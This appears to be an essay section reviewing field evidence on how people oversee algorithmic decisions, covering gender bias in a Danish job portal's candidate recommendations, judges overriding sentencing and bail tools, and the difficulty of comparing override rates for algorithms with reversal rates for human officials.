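The newest field evidence is *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, an algorithm suggested 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could skip the suggestions, but for 37,070 jobs they looked through them before searching for themselves.

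Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means parity and a lower number means men were more likely to be selected. The algorithm's row shows who recruiters would have contacted if they had chosen the people at the top of its list.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiter who skipped the list | 0.813 |
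| Recruiter who checked the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| – contacts from the list | 0.791 |
| – contacts from her own later search | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest selection. Recruiters clearly chose a more balanced group from the list than the algorithm's ranking would have given them. The claim that checking the list made their later searches fairer is much less certain, because recruiters chose when to check it, often based on the industry and how hard the job looked.

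Much of the apparent benefit of combining people and AI could come from the kinds of job involved. In the paper's figures, the algorithm's top candidates scored 0.710 on the jobs where recruiters checked the list. The average over all jobs was 0.699, which implies roughly 0.68 where recruiters skipped it. The algorithm's choices were therefore already about 0.03 closer to parity on the checked jobs before recruiters did anything. The recruiters' final contacts were only 0.041 closer. (The paper's text gives this difference as 0.063, which doesn't match its averages.)

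Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, so the improvement is harder to explain as a response to unfairness. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have wanted a more diverse shortlist, perhaps without realising it. They also think the algorithm may have learned a bias from the years when recruiters could see names and photos. If so, a recruiter who cared only about skills would have reduced the bias without trying.

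### What overseers respond to

Some of these records are consistent with people overriding decisions they expect to be unfair. Ge and colleagues discuss a study of a sentencing tool in Virginia, where judges departed from the recommendations partly to be lenient with young defendants. The tool aimed only to predict risk. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance will see a harsh recommendation as unfair even if she accepts the prediction behind it.

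But judges in Virginia were also more lenient with white defendants who had high risk scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores. A rule could fit this too if we assume that some judges see a harsh sentence as a greater wrong when the defendant is white, but a rule that flexible could fit any behaviour, so it wouldn't explain the overrides. Paoli avoids this problem by having his reviewers act as spectators first, which gives a separate measure of what they consider fair. Court records contain no such measure, so a researcher has to infer what a judge considers fair from the same overrides she is trying to explain.

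Private information is easier to reconcile with the rule, because it changes how much unfairness an overseer expects. Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict judges' decisions from the recorded facts. The best judges made better decisions than the algorithm predicted for them, which suggests that they were using information missing from the records. The other judges made worse decisions than predicted, so whatever they added was mostly noise. In a survey, the best judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race.

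The worse judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, although nothing about the low-risk people had changed. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event, which would mean the judges misjudged the risk. Albright points out that the judges could also have feared blame, if such an arrest makes the public watch them more closely. The remedy depends on the explanation, because better information would help a judge who misjudges the risk but not one who is worried about the next election.

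Albright also cites evidence from US immigration detention, where releases fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release people. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so releases may have fallen either because officers had new information or because they could no longer point to a recommendation to defend a release.

Workload may also matter, though none of these studies isolates its effect. Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the gender balance varied from month to month. An overseer with no time to check may accept a recommendation she would otherwise reject, or ignore the system because reading its output is extra work.

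### The missing human comparison

The bail records, like the hiring and parole experiments, have no comparison group that received the same recommendations from a colleague. Judges rejected 54% of the algorithm's recommendations to detain, but they might have rejected just as many from a colleague. The records therefore show when people override algorithms, but not whether they treat algorithms differently from people.

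Supervisors correct their staff's decisions, and tribunals overturn officials' refusals of benefits. The rates of these reversals are hard to compare with override rates for algorithms because the two usually count different things.

Suppose officials make 1,000 benefit decisions and get 100 wrong. Half of the people they wronged appeal, as do 18 people whose decisions were correct. A tribunal corrects all 50 errors and upholds the other 18 decisions, so it overturns 74% of appeals. An algorithm also gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a caseworker who checks all 1,000 corrects 50, an override rate of 5%. Both systems made the same number of errors and had the same number corrected, but the override rates make the human officials appear to face far more opposition.

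Dividing the tribunal's reversals by all 1,000 decisions would fix the comparison in this example, but real reviews differ in other ways. A tribunal may hear from the claimant and see new documents, whereas the caseworker may have only the information the system had. Some appeal bodies decide whether a decision was reasonable, not whether they would have made it themselves. A supervisor who corrects a member of staff also has to keep working with that person.

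Even an office that used both people and AI would have trouble comparing how often their decisions were overridden if it gave the AI the simple cases. To test whether overseers treat the two differently, the office could randomly assign cases to a human or an AI for a first decision and have the same overseers review both. It would then compare only similar cases with the same first decision, such as a refusal, since the AI might refuse more people. If overseers changed about 30% of refusals, the office would need roughly 1,300 human refusals and 1,300 AI refusals to reliably detect a difference of 5 percentage points, and more if a few overseers reviewed them all. A large agency could collect that many if it recorded who made each first decision and kept records of the decisions that nobody changed.
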